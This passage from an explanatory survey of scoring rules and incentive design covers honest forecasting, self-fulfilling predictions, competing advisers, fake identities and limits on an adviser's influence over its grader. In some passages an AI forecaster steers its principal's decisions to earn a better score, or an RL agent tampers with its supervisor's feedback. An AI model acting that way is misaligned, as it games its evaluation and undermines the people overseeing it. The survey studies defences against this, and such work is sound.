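Even when a correct forecast exists, an ordinary score may not reward it, as with the recruiter. Boeken and colleagues show that the adviser may even misstate the forecast that the principal will check. Suppose the ministry can send emergency fuel by road or by rail, and the stations would stay open with probability 0.5 if it goes by road and 0.25 if it goes by rail. The ministry uses rail if the road forecast is at most 0.4 and the rail forecast is at least 0.4, and road otherwise. If the adviser is honest, the fuel goes by road and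 she expects a Brier score of −0.25. If she reports 0.4 for both, the fuel goes by rail and she expects a better score, −0.21, although her rail forecast is false. The incentive remains even if the ministry chooses at random a third of the time, unless it also divides her score by the probability of choosing the option it chose.

That decision rule is unusual. If the ministry simply takes the option with the best average result, it can pay

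u + Δ × s,

where u is its own result on a scale from 0 to 1, s is a strictly proper score on the same scale, and Δ is smaller than the gap between the average results of any two options. This is the general form of the accuracy bonus for well-separated advertising campaigns described earlier. Let u be 1 if the stations stay open, let s be 1 minus the squared error, and let Δ be 0.2. The adviser expects 0.65 if she is honest. If she steers the ministry to rail, she expects at most 0.41, and if she exaggerates the chance for road to 0.9, she expects 0.62.

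The ministry can also treat its public announcement as the action. The adviser tells it in private that the chance of a shortage would be 0.3 if it announced 0, 0.6 if it announced 0.6, and 0.8 if it announced 1. Drivers never see her report, so it affects them only through the announcement. The same payment, with Δ below 0.2, gives her a reason to be honest about whichever announcement the ministry chooses, and she no longer has an incentive to mislead drivers. But a ministry that cares only about avoiding a shortage now has an incentive to mislead them by announcing 0, when the true chance would be 0.3.

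Another scheme from the same preprint rewards self-consistency directly, and works even when the forecast affects the outcome through other routes. Suppose the ministry publishes the same forecast r in n similar towns, where shortages occur independently, and a fraction v of the towns run dry. It deducts an amount proportional to

(v − r)² − v(1 − v)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for the chance variation in v, so the average deduction is proportional to (f(r) − r)². The adviser no longer gains by making shortages more predictable, and her best report is 0.6. Two towns are enough in theory, but a single national shortage would not provide the repeated cases this scheme needs. Boeken and colleagues tested their estimates only on synthetic data.

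### When several forecasts would prove correct

A self-consistent forecast tells people the truth about what will happen, but the adviser may have had more than one to choose from. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts a bank run. Depositors react to the forecast, and the chance of a run becomes

r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

If the system forecast a run with probability 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, the run would then have that probability. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0.1 or 0.9 scores −0.09 on average, while 0.6 scores −0.24. A system restricted to these self-consistent forecasts would avoid 0.6 but be indifferent between 0.1, after which the bank would probably survive, and 0.9, after which it would probably fail. If it could report any probability, it would score best by reporting that a run was certain, and the run would then happen with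 probability 0.946.

The exponential scores that keep errors small don't solve this problem. If the curve rises with r, it favors a forecast near 0.9. A principal who knows that a run is the bad outcome can reverse the curve to favor a forecast near 0.1, but the score then rewards a particular outcome as well as accuracy.

The result of repeated correction is more arbitrary. A system that starts below 0.6 moves towards 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 moves towards 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than a system that picks whichever future earns it the highest score, but depositors may still lose their bank because of where the training started.

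The scheme that deducts only for error also rewards 0.1 and 0.9 equally, so even a tiny stake in the outcome could determine which one the adviser reports. If she had bet against the bank, she could report 0.9, cause the run, collect her winnings and still pass an audit of her accuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such forecasts only when exactly one forecast is self-consistent and that forecast is desirable. Alternatively, a regulator could ask her in private how likely a run would be after each of several announcements. If she answered honestly, the regulator would learn that 0.1 and 0.9 would both prove correct and could publish 0.1. She would have to lie to the regulator to get 0.9 published instead.

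## Using several advisers: competing scores and earned influence

A principal who can hire two equally well-informed advisers can pay each for being more accurate than the other. Hudson (2024) proved in *Joint Scoring Rules* that such payments let the principal take the best option every time and still get an honest forecast for it, without using a lottery or giving anyone a share of the result.

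### Paying the difference between two scores

Suppose the firm that needs parts hires Maria and Tom, who both know that supplier A would deliver on time with probability 0.6 and supplier B with probability 0.1. Each privately reports a probability for each supplier, and the firm orders from the supplier with the highest single report. After the delivery date, the firm pays Maria her Brier score for the supplier it used minus Tom's, and pays Tom his score minus hers. The payments are *zero-sum* because one adviser gains exactly what the other loses.

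If Maria were the only adviser, she could raise her average score by 0.15 by reporting 0.05 for A, because the firm would order from B. This fails with Tom there because he still reports 0.6 for A, so the firm orders from A and scores Maria's report of 0.05. Her expected score is −0.5425 and his is −0.24, so the lie puts her 0.3025 behind him and costs her $302.50 under the $1,000 contract. She could still get the firm to order from B by overstating B's chances, but she would have to report more than 0.6 for B, which would put her expected score at least 0.25 (0.5²) below Tom's.

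If p is the true chance for the supplier the firm uses, and r_M and r_T are Maria's and Tom's reports for it, her average payment is

(r_T − p)² − (r_M − p)².

The term p(1 − p), which reflects how hard the delivery is to predict, appears in both scores and cancels. A lone adviser steers the firm to B because B's delivery is easier to predict, but Maria gains no advantage over Tom by doing so because it is easier for him to predict too. This is how the scheme avoids Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result for a single adviser. An honest adviser with an honest rival expects zero whichever option the principal takes.

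If Maria and Tom both understate A by reporting 0.05, the firm orders from B and both earn zero. But either could then report 0.6 instead, win A the order and earn 0.3025 from the other. Hudson shows that in every equilibrium the principal takes the best option and both advisers forecast it honestly. He also proves that any symmetric scheme with this property must be zero-sum.

A firm may not want to ignore the lower of two forecasts. With two advisers, it can safely average the forecasts if it wants the highest average result, but averaging can fail in a larger group. Suppose twelve advisers all report 0 for A and 0.1 for B. If one switches to 1 for A and 0 for B, the averages are 0.083 and 0.092, so the firm still orders from B and no adviser can gain by dissenting alone. The firm can fix this by picking one adviser at random and following her forecasts, because a dissenter then has a one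 in twelve chance of getting A the order and beating the others.

The scheme also provides more information than paying advisers a share of the result. The company with two advertising campaigns could get an honest forecast of how likely each possible profit is from the campaign it chose, including the chance of earning nothing. It could also choose the safer campaign, since the payments depend only on accuracy.

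A simpler way to use two advisers is to give them different jobs. One recommends a supplier in return for a share of the result, and the other forecasts how the recommended supplier will perform and receives an ordinary proper score. This works even if the advisers know different things, but the firm must be able to measure its result and want the highest average result.

### Forecasts for the options the firm rejects

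Neither Maria nor Tom gains by lying about B, but a small lie doesn't reduce their pay. A large lie is risky if B is nearly as good as A, because the other adviser can profit from it. Suppose B's true chance is 0.55 and Maria reports 0.3. Tom can get B the order by reporting slightly more than 0.6 for it, and he earns about 0.25² − 0.05², or 0.06. To be safe, Maria has to stay within about 0.05 of the truth. If B's chance is only 0.1, Tom would have to exaggerate so much to get B the order that he couldn't profit even if Maria reported 0.

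The firm could order from any supplier on which the advisers disagree, and from the better one only if they agree about both. This would give both advisers a strict incentive to be honest about every supplier. Hudson warns that this rule depends on perfect agreement. If Maria gave B a chance of 0.10 and Tom gave it 0.11, the firm would order from B.

Partial randomisation is more practical. Suppose a third supplier, C, has a 0.5 chance of delivering on time. The firm could order from C 1 per cent of the time and never from B. Hudson shows that, under mild conditions on how the firm randomises, both advisers are then honest about A and C, and the firm ends up choosing suppliers with the same probabilities as if it had known the truth. With a single adviser, the firm would have to give every option, including B, some chance of being chosen.

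The firm also doesn't have to divide scores by small probabilities, so no payment exceeds $1,000. However, the incentive to be honest about C is weak. A report that is wrong by 0.2 costs the adviser $40 if the firm orders from C, but only 40 cents on average.

### Detailed options and forecasts that change events

Hudson mainly wanted to deal with forecasts that change what they predict. The regulator worried about a bank run could privately ask two advisers how likely a run would be after each possible announcement. Neither adviser would gain by steering the regulator towards an announcement with a more predictable result.

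The options must be specific enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about several restaurants without saying what she would order. If an adviser predicts that she will not enjoy her meal at one of them, she may order something cheap there and make the forecast come true. Listing every dish at every restaurant reduces this problem but produces a very long list.

The professor can search the list by splitting it in half and asking what would happen if she went on to choose from each half. She keeps the better half and repeats, so 1,024 dishes take ten comparisons. Alternatively, another adviser can first predict which dish she will choose, and then she only needs to compare that dish with all the others.

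### When the advisers know different things

These results assume that Maria and Tom have the same information. Suppose instead that Tom visits A's factory and learns that it will deliver late, while Maria still gives A a 0.6 chance of delivering on time. Tom honestly reports 0 for A, but the firm follows Maria's higher forecast and orders from A. The delivery is late and Tom wins $360. He can't prevent the mistake by telling the truth, and would lose money if he prevented it by exaggerating B's chances.

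Unequal information can also make lying profitable, because an adviser gains more when the firm chooses the supplier her rival knows least about. Suppose Maria knows the true chances, while Tom believes they are 0.45 for A and 0.5 for B. If Maria is honest, the firm orders from A and she beats Tom by 0.15², or $22.50 on average. If she reports 0.4 for A, the firm relies on Tom's forecasts and orders from B. Her forecast of 0.1 for B is correct, so she expects to win 0.4², or $160.

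The competition does give both advisers a reason to stay informed. If only one of them visits the factory, he wins $240 on average from the other, so both will go if a visit costs less than that. They then have the same information again, and the firm orders correctly. But their scores cancel out, so the firm has to pay for both visits through fixed fees, even though both advisers learn the same facts.

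Hudson names unequal information as the main theoretical problem still to solve.

### Training a model against itself

A developer could give both advisers the same information by using two copies of one AI model. Hudson tested this in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated principal usually chose the actions that looked best according to the forecasts. Training could reward a model for influencing the principal's choice.

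A model trained on its own score became very accurate about the actions the principal took, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The principal's results also stopped improving. The zero-sum versions kept improving on both measures. In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer the principal. Training it against a slightly different version of itself removed more of this behaviour, and faster, than taking away the reward for steering did.

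The two versions differed only because the program randomly switched off parts of the network. Two advisers would differ much more if only one had visited the factory. Hudson calls for tests in more complex environments and with real data.

Outside training, whether the scheme works depends on how a model treats its copy. A model that takes the copy's report as fixed loses by lying, but one that expects the copy to match its own report earns zero for every answer and has no reason to prefer the true one. Copies also share mistakes. If both wrongly give A a 0.05 chance, the firm orders from B, neither copy loses anything, and the firm never finds out that they were wrong about A.

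### Bribes and collusion

B's owner might bribe Maria. As long as Tom is honest, getting B the order would cost her at least $250, so a smaller bribe won't change her report. Averaging the forecasts would protect the firm less, because Maria could then get B the order by reporting 0 for A and slightly more than 0.5 for B, and would lose only about $160.

If B's owner bribes both advisers, they can understate A together, and their scores cancel. Either could still earn $250 or more by breaking the agreement and reporting 0.6 for A, so each needs a bribe at least that large unless they can hold each other to the deal. Someone who secretly controls both advisers always earns zero in total from their scores, so even a one-dollar bribe is enough.

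### Paying for each improvement

Maria and Tom also have to report without seeing each other's forecasts. If Tom could read Maria's first, he could copy it without doing any research, and both would earn zero even though Maria had done research. Hanson's *market scoring rule*, the payment used in the decision markets described earlier, lets advisers read one another's forecasts but pays each only for what she adds.

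Suppose the firm has already ordered from A and wants to know whether the parts will arrive on time. It posts an opening forecast of 0.5. Maria raises it to 0.6, and Tom later raises it to 0.8. Maria's score cancels when we add their payments, so the firm pays only Tom's score minus the opening forecast's score. With the Brier score and the $1,000 contract, the total cannot exceed $250, however many people take part.

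A market can make the same payments by selling securities. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, set out the logarithmic version, in which people trade with an automatic dealer. If they have bought q₁ securities that pay $1 for a timely delivery and q₂ that pay $1 for a late one, the dealer sets the price of the first at

e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

The number b determines how much money it takes to move the price. If b is 1,000 and nobody has traded yet, the price is 50 cents. To raise it to 60 cents, Maria buys about 405 securities for $223. She gains $182 if the delivery is on time and loses $223 if it is late. These amounts equal 1,000 times the change in the logarithmic score when a forecast moves from 0.5 to 0.6.

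When forecasts guide a decision, an adviser may distort them to steer the principal, as in Othman and Sandholm's example of a forecast raised to 0.81. The previous forecast has the same role here as Maria's rival, and the adviser wants the principal to choose the option that the previous forecast is most wrong about. Chen and colleagues point out that she can also steer the principal by understating the other option.

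An outside stake can give an adviser reason to misreport even if the decision doesn't affect the event. Suppose several people forecast the rain for the mayor, the public forecast is 0.4, which is correct, and the hall owner's relative raises it to 0.51. He loses about $12 on average but gets his $40 kickback if the mayor then hires the hall. If a neutral forecaster reports after him, she can earn the same $12 by restoring 0.4. The mayor is therefore safest if nobody can be sure of reporting last.

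Advisers who can report repeatedly may also mislead one another. Suppose Maria believes an event has a 0.9 chance of happening, and the public forecast is 0.5. Correcting it honestly earns her $160 on average. If she lowers the forecast to 0.1, she expects to lose $480. But if Tom trusts her and lowers it further, to 0.05, she can then raise it to 0.9. She expects to earn $722.50 from that second move, for a total of $242.50. The extra $82.50 comes from Tom's expected loss. If he had ignored her, she would have expected only $160 in total, and if she had missed her second turn, she would have expected to lose $480. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, under certain conditions, such markets eventually combine everyone's information despite these tactics.

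In autumn 2025, Brown and McCormick tried to extend the logarithmic market to reward people for revealing their reasoning. They could not find a version that met their goals without exposing the market to damaging attacks, and they still had no principled way to use it to make decisions.

### Contests with a single prize

Organisations often rank forecasters by their scores and reward only the best. A single large prize attracts attention and is easy to pay, but it makes advisers care about winning rather than their average score.

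Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which one forecaster believes an event has a 0.8 chance of happening and another believes it has a 0.9 chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 0.2 chance. If she instead reports 0.95, she wins if the event happens, which by her own estimate raises her chance of winning to 0.8.

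Real contestants use this kind of strategy. Andrew Landgraf won the machine-learning site Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict college basketball results. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest. Their solution turns the difference between scores into the odds of a lottery. With two forecasters, the first wins with probability

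½ + ½(s₁ − s₂),

where each s is 1 minus the squared error. In the example, the first forecaster has a 50.5 per cent chance of winning if she reports 0.8 and a 49.4 per cent chance if she reports 0.95. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter because she can only win the prize or not win it.

The lottery is barely better than a coin toss at finding the better forecaster. For one event and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, no honest contest does better. With many events, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and award the prize to whoever wins the most. The better forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100 per cent as the number of events grows, but slowly when the forecasts are close. If the first forecaster were right in 10,000 independent cases like this one, she would win the prize about 84 per cent of the time. This version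 also requires that the forecasters can learn nothing about one event from another.

### Fake identities

Online, one person can often pose as several advisers. This gains her nothing directly under a market scoring rule, because moving a forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 under one name and from 0.6 to 0.8 under another earns the same total as moving it from 0.5 to 0.8 under one name. But in the lottery contest, entering twice against one equally accurate rival raises her chance of winning from one-half to two-thirds.

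Fake identities are particularly harmful where the principal combines many unpaid opinions, as in recommender systems, which use people's past ratings to suggest films, books or articles. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, mention a side market in which people could buy favourable votes on the article site Digg. Some defences try to recognise fake accounts. Resnick and Sami instead let an account influence recommendations only after it has proved useful, an approach they introduced in *The influence limiter* (2007).

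### Influence that advisers have to earn

In a simple version of the method, based on squared errors, a system publishes a forecast of whether a user will like a film, and each reviewer may revise it. Every reviewer has a reputation, which starts close to zero. If a reviewer's reputation is 0.1, the public forecast moves only a tenth of the way towards her report.

Once the user has rated the film, the system compares the squared error of the reviewer's report with that of the forecast she revised. It multiplies the difference by the influence she had, then adds the result to her reputation if her report was more accurate or subtracts it if her report was less accurate. A reviewer whose reputation reaches 1 has full influence.

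In the table, a new reviewer starts with a reputation of 0.1, and the public forecast is 0.5 before each of her reports.

| Round | Her report | Public forecast after her report | Did the user like the film? | Improvement in squared error | New reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.540 | Yes | 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24 | 0.124 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.450 | No | 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.562 | No | 0.25 − 0.81 = −0.56 | 0.068 |

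She loses more than half her reputation after her third report. On balance, her reports have still slightly improved the public forecast over the three rounds, reducing its total squared error from 0.75 to about 0.73.

A squared error is never more than 1, so a reviewer with a reputation of 0.154 can add at most 0.154 to the error of the next forecast, and she would lose at least as much reputation as the error she added. Over her career, the harm she does can exceed the good by no more than the reputation she started with. If the system expects an attacker to have at most n fake identities and gives each a starting reputation of c/n, their total net damage is at most c. For example, ten identities that each start at 0.1 can together do no more net damage than replacing one perfect forecast with a completely wrong one. The guarantee holds however few reviewers are honest, subject to mild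 technical assumptions about the attack. A reviewer who wants as much influence as possible should also rate honestly.

The drawback is that the system ignores much of what honest newcomers report. A reviewer who starts at 0.1 and improves the result by 0.24 every time needs 11 rounds to earn full influence. To protect equally well against 1,000 fake identities, the system would have to start her at 0.001, and she would need 33 rounds. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest reviewer grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n/c, so a hundredfold increase in fake identities adds a fixed amount to the loss.

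They also prove that no equally robust system can do fundamentally better in the worst case. An attacker can submit random ratings, and it takes many rounds to tell a lucky guesser from an informed one. A system that had to withstand unlimited fake identities would need to ignore everyone. A principal who hires named consultants knows how many there are, and so can give each more influence from the start.

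*Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering*, which cites both of Resnick and Sami's conference papers, shows that a widely used method of recommending what similar users liked is highly vulnerable to manipulation, and proposes more robust methods. In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Christiano (2014) presents a protocol for people who must repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. It limits the damage each malicious user can do. The worst-case loss per user grows more slowly than the average number of dealings and does not depend on the size of the community.

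The influence limiter counts errors, which may not match what the principal loses. A consultant could earn full influence through 11 good forecasts about $1,000 orders and then use it to misdirect a $1 million order. Weighting each error by the money at stake would prevent this, but then success on small orders would earn her very little influence over large ones.

Resnick and Sami point out that their measure covers only the immediate effect of a rating. An attacker may also mislead the reviewers or the software that act after her, and this is easier in a recommender system than in a market because she can often work out how the software will respond. They also list selection bias as an open problem, since users rate only some of the items. The method treats users' ratings as the truth, so if an enthusiastic review made users rate a film more highly, the reviewer would earn influence by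 changing their opinion.

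## Limiting an adviser's influence over its own evaluation

Like the film reviewer, the consultant who predicts that a training course will "improve teamwork" can influence the judgement that determines her reward. A company could prevent this by hiding her report from everyone, but then the report couldn't guide the decision. In a preprint, Della Penna proposes what he calls *settlement factorization*, which lets each report influence the decision freely but prevents it from influencing whatever determines its author's pay.

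### Separating the decision from the grade

Suppose a company has booked the course for one department and asks the consultant whether it will improve teamwork there. If she says yes, the company books the course for all the other departments. Six months later the first department's manager, who has her report, judges whether teamwork improved. The company pays her $1,000 if her answer matches his judgment and nothing otherwise.

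The company could instead hire an outside assessor who interviews the staff, follows rules fixed in advance and never sees the consultant's report. The assessor's ruling is a *reference label*. Given the company's decision and everyone else's reports, the consultant's report has no further effect on the ruling. The assessor may notice that every department is now taking the course, but this is acceptable because the consultant's report was meant to affect that decision. If the decision itself creates problems, as when a firm learns only about the supplier it uses, the company still needs one of the remedies described earlier.

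In the AI marketplaces Della Penna considers, the system first reduces each provider's report to an official record of its claims and forecasts. It can use every record to choose a provider, but it grades the provider on other evidence, such as hidden tests. It then writes its public explanation from the recorded decision, so that the explanation can't become a second verdict. Using a separate prompt for grading doesn't limit the provider's influence if that prompt contains the provider's report, a summary based on it or grading criteria that the provider can change.

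AI researchers had already used a similar separation in training. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), a learning program takes one action but asks its supervisor to evaluate another, which it picks independently. If the action it takes corrupts the supervisor's feedback, the corruption doesn't systematically favour that action, so training doesn't reinforce the tampering.

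### Measuring leakage

Few organisations can keep a report entirely away from the people who judge it, so most need to know how much influence they can tolerate. *Leakage*, written ε, is the largest *total variation distance* between the label the company uses and the reference label. For two coins, this distance is the difference between their chances of landing heads, so a fair coin and one that lands heads 56 per cent of the time are 0.06 apart. If a friend picked one at random and showed you the result of a single toss, your best guess about which coin it was would be right 53 per cent of the time.

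When there are more than two possible results, the distance is the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of results. If the manager would rule "improved" with probability 0.51 in a case where the assessor would do so with probability 0.45, leakage is at least 0.06. ε is the largest such gap over every report the consultant might send and everything she might know.

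The damage also depends on the *label sensitivity* L, the most that her pay can change when the label changes and her report stays the same. Here L is $1,000, or 1 in thousands of dollars. Moving 0.06 of probability from one ruling to the other changes her average pay by at most 0.06 × $1,000, or $60. In general, replacing the assessor with the manager changes her average pay for a given report and decision by at most Lε. The logarithmic score has no finite L because one bad result can cost her an unlimited amount, so a principal who uses it here must cap the loss.

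### The condition for honest advice

Let m be the honesty margin under the reference label, the smallest amount by which an honest report pays more than any false one. Suppose the consultant always knows enough to consider one of the assessor's two possible rulings at least 55 per cent likely. An honest answer then earns her at least $550 on average and a false one at most $450, so m is 0.10. Her *decision interest* D is the most that lying could gain her from the decision itself. If the course provider pays her a $20 commission when the company books the other departments, D is 0.02.

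Using the manager's ruling can lower her pay for an honest answer by up to Lε and raise her pay for a false one by up to Lε. Both can happen together, which is where the 2 in the condition comes from. After subtracting her commission, honesty still earns her at least m − D − 2Lε more than lying, so she does best to be honest if

m > D + 2Lε.

With a leakage of 0.06, the right-hand side is 0.02 + 0.12, or 0.14, and the condition fails. The company's *influence budget*, the largest leakage it can tolerate, is (m − D)/(2L), or 0.04. Offsetting the manager's commission with one of Boutilier's compensation payments could raise the budget to 0.05, but that would still be less than her leakage of 0.06.

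### Moving the label and pandering to the judge

Della Penna gives two examples to show that this bound isn't too conservative. We can adapt them to a consultant who thinks the assessor would find an improvement with probability 0.45, so her honest answer is "no". The table leaves out her commission.

| How the manager rules | Chance of "improved" if she says no | Chance of "improved" if she says yes | Average pay for an honest "no" | Average pay for a false "yes" |
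|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the assessor | 0.45 | 0.45 | $550 | $450 |
| Swayed by a favourable report | 0.45 | 0.51 | $550 | $510 |
| Generous whatever she says | 0.51 | 0.51 | $490 | $510 |

If the adviser's false but favourable report sways the manager, his ruling is more likely to match it. This reduces her honesty margin by Lε, from $100 to $40, which is still more than the commission.

The generous manager does more harm, although nothing the adviser writes affects his ruling. She knows he tends to see improvement, and she earns more by agreeing with him than with the assessor. This pandering lowers her margin by the full 2Lε, from $100 to −$20. With the commission, she gains $40 by lying, exactly the amount by which the condition fails.

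This counts as leakage even though the consultant's report hasn't influenced anything. Della Penna also considers a narrower measure, which compares only the rulings that would follow the consultant's possible reports. That measure is zero for the generous manager, so a company that relied on it would find nothing wrong while the consultant told the company what the manager wanted to hear.

### Forecasts on a continuous scale

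When the adviser can report any probability, no positive leakage is small enough to satisfy the condition. A tiny lie barely changes the adviser's expected Brier score, so the smallest margin over all possible lies is zero.

For m to be positive, the contract must sort reports into a few categories, and the adviser must never be close to indifferent between two of them. The official record can sort reports by treating 0.601 and 0.6 as the same forecast, but it can't prevent her from holding beliefs that leave her nearly indifferent. For example, a consultant who thinks the chance of an improvement is 0.501 loses only $2 on average by answering "no".

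If we calculate the margin separately for each belief p, an honest yes-or-no answer earns |2p − 1| more than a false one. With a decision interest of 0.02 and a leakage of 0.06, the guarantee holds when this margin exceeds 0.14, so p must be below 0.43 or above 0.57. The consultant may lie if her belief is between those values. As with the mayor's forecaster, lies near the threshold do little harm if the company is also nearly indifferent there.

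For a continuous Brier forecast, the same argument limits the size of a lie but doesn't rule lying out. A lie of size d lowers the consultant's expected score by d², so it can benefit her only if d² is less than D + 2Lε, which allows lies of up to 0.37 in this example. The actual distortion depends on how the judge errs, and a small amount of leakage can produce a much larger exaggeration. Suppose the consultant has no commission and the manager adds 6 percentage points to the chance of "improved" whatever she reports. She then overstates that chance by 6 points and gains only $3.60 on average. But if he adds the 6 points only after a forecast of at least 0.9, a consultant who believes 0.7 does best to exaggerate by 20 points and report 0.9, which raises her average pay from $790 to $798.

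### Why higher pay may not help

The company might try to outbid the consultant's commission by paying her more. If it multiplies its payments by c, it multiplies both m and L by c but leaves D unchanged. The condition becomes

c(m − 2Lε) > D.

If leakage were 0.045, honesty would be worth at least $10 more than lying for every $1,000 at stake, so the company could outweigh the $20 commission by offering more than $2,000 for a correct answer. But with leakage of 0.06, m is smaller than 2Lε, so the left-hand side is negative for every c. If the manager is generous, raising the payment from $1,000 to $10,000 increases the consultant's gain from lying from $40 to $220, because she earns ten times as much for agreeing with him.

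Its influence budget can't exceed m/(2L), or 0.05, however much the company pays. Higher pay also doesn't help if the commission grows at the same rate, as it might if the course provider paid her a percentage of a budget that grew with her fee.

### Random audits

The company could solve the problem by always using the assessor, but this may be expensive. Instead it can use the assessor in a randomly chosen fraction a of cases and the manager in the rest. The consultant doesn't know which of them will judge her, so from her point of view leakage falls to (1 − a)ε. Substituting this into the condition gives

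a > 1 − (m − D)/(2Lε) = 1 − 0.08/0.12 = 1/3.

Suppose the company audits 40 per cent of cases and the manager is generous. The chance of an "improved" ruling is then 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.51 = 0.486. An honest "no" earns the consultant $514 on average, while a false "yes" earns her $486 plus her $20 commission, so she earns $8 more on average by being honest.

The consultant must not be able to predict or affect the draw. If the company audited only reports that arrived in the first half of the month, she could send her false ones in the second half. Della Penna suggests using a public source of random numbers or committing to a secret random number beforehand.

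These audits replace the manager's ruling and involve no fine, unlike the audits in Chan's scheme. Fining the consultant whenever the manager and the assessor disagreed would often punish her for bad luck. If the manager and the assessor each ruled "improved" about half the time and their rulings were independent, they would disagree in about half the cases even if the consultant was always honest.

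Suppose the manager's ruling costs the company $100 of his time and the assessor's costs $700. Auditing a third of cases raises the average cost from $100 to $300 and lowers leakage from 0.06 to 0.04, so the company pays $100 for each 0.01 of leakage removed. In general, the cost per unit of leakage removed is the extra cost of the reference label divided by ε.

Della Penna concludes that a principal should buy enough auditing to satisfy the condition or none at all. Spending $150 to reduce leakage from 0.06 to 0.045 would leave the company without a guarantee. This all-or-nothing advice is reasonable if the company knows only the smallest margin. But partial auditing can still be useful if the consultant's beliefs vary from case to case, because the same $150 narrows the range in which she might lie from 0.43–0.57 to about 0.445–0.555.

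### Paying members of a crowd

An adviser can also lose her incentive to be honest because her report has too little influence on what the principal pays for. Suppose a company wants to connect two old databases, which will work only if both use the same file format. Each database has 11 employees who remember something about it, and each of them is right about its format with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The company takes a majority vote on each database's format and records whether the two results match. It later finds out whether the formats actually match.

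The company could pay everyone based only on this shared record and the outcome. But an employee's answer changes the record only if the other ten people who know that database split five to five, which happens with probability 0.103. Della Penna proves that if such a scheme always pays each person between $0 and $1,000, nobody's honesty margin can exceed $103. With a simple bonus of $1,000 each for a correct record, lying about a format would cost an employee only about $35. With 101 employees per database, the $103 limit falls to just over a cent.

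A *leave-one-out* label avoids this dilution. The company compares each employee's answer with the majority view of the other ten, tossing a coin if they are tied, and pays $1,000 for a match. An employee's own answer can't affect the label, so leakage is zero. The others' majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, so an honest answer matches it with probability 0.66 and a false one with probability 0.34. The margin is therefore 0.32, or about $320. With 101 employees, it rises to about $400.

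The calculation assumes that the other ten answer honestly and that nobody controls several of the names. It also leaves out pay that depends on an employee's own answer as well as the outcome, and the limit on shared payments doesn't apply to such pay. If connecting the databases revealed the format of each one, the company could pay each employee for being right about her own. That would give a margin of 0.40 in a crowd of any size.

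### Constructing a reference label from any judge

The company in the training example could hire an assessor, but other principals may have only one judge. In the preprint, Della Penna shows how to construct a reference label from that judge by running the same evaluation on a substitute report, which he calls a *ghost*. The principal draws the ghost at random from a list fixed in advance. A language model can judge the case afresh with a different report in its input, whereas a human manager can't forget the real report.

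Suppose a language model rules "improved" with probability 0.45 after the consultant answers "no" and 0.57 after she answers "yes". If the ghost is equally likely to give either answer, the reference label is "improved" with probability 0.51, and leakage is 0.06. No reference label could have lower leakage, because 0.51 is halfway between 0.45 and 0.57. If the ghost always says "no", the probability is 0.45 and leakage is 0.12.

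The general theorem works in the same way. The leakage measured against a ghost is at most the largest distance between the labels that follow any two of the adviser's reports, and the leakage against any other reference label is at least half that distance. The leakage against a ghost is therefore at most twice the leakage against the best possible reference. Della Penna compares this to the revelation principle, an economic theorem that lets designers study complicated schemes by considering only those in which people report their information directly.

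However, a ghost has the same biases as the judge. The generous manager would rule "improved" with probability 0.51 after any report, so the leakage measured against a ghost is zero. The consultant still does better by pandering to him, because an honest "no" already has a margin of −$20 under the ghost label. The theorem guarantees that a reference label exists, but that label may not reward honesty.

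Leakage also depends on what we count as the label. Della Penna allows the payment itself to be the label, which makes the theorem apply to every payment scheme. But under the $1,000 Brier contract, a forecast of 0.8 earns $960 or $360 and a forecast of 0.6 earns $840 or $640. The two sets of payments don't overlap, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum, even if nobody can influence the event. In that case, counting the event as the label would give a leakage of zero. Finding the most favourable description of an arbitrary scheme remains an open problem.

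### Limiting influence by design

A principal can also design the evaluation so that no report can change its result by much. Computer scientists developed *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee of this kind, so that someone who sees a published statistic can learn very little about whether any one person's record was in the underlying database. Here the adviser's report plays the role of the record, and the label plays the role of the statistic. An evaluation is δ-differentially private in the adviser's report if replacing that report with any other multiplies the probability of any set of results by at most e^δ.

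Della Penna proves that leakage is then at most 1 − e^(−δ), using as the reference the same evaluation with a blank or standard report. Ghazi and Issa (2023), in *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy*, give the exact maximum,

(e^δ − 1)/(e^δ + 1),

a bound that also appears in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013). The difference matters in practice. To keep leakage within the budget of 0.04, the company would need a δ of about 0.041 according to the looser formula, but 0.08 is enough according to the exact one. It can therefore let a report change the probability of a ruling by about 8 per cent of its value instead of 4.

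Economists have used differential privacy for a related purpose. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) surveys schemes in which nobody can gain much by lying because no single report has much effect on the result. The drawback is that nobody loses much by lying either. The consultant's contract avoids this problem because her pay depends directly on her answer as well as on the ruling.

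One way to provide the guarantee is to add random noise to the label, but this reduces the adviser's incentive to be honest. Della Penna leaves the exact trade-off to later work. In the consultant's contract, adding noise to the final ruling doesn't help. If the company replaced half the rulings with coin tosses, leakage would fall from 0.06 to 0.03, but m would also fall, from 0.10 to 0.05. The condition would require 0.05 to exceed 0.02 + 0.06, so it would still fail. The noise has the same effect on her incentives as halving her pay. Withholding her report from the judge is better because it removes her influence without making the ruling less informative.

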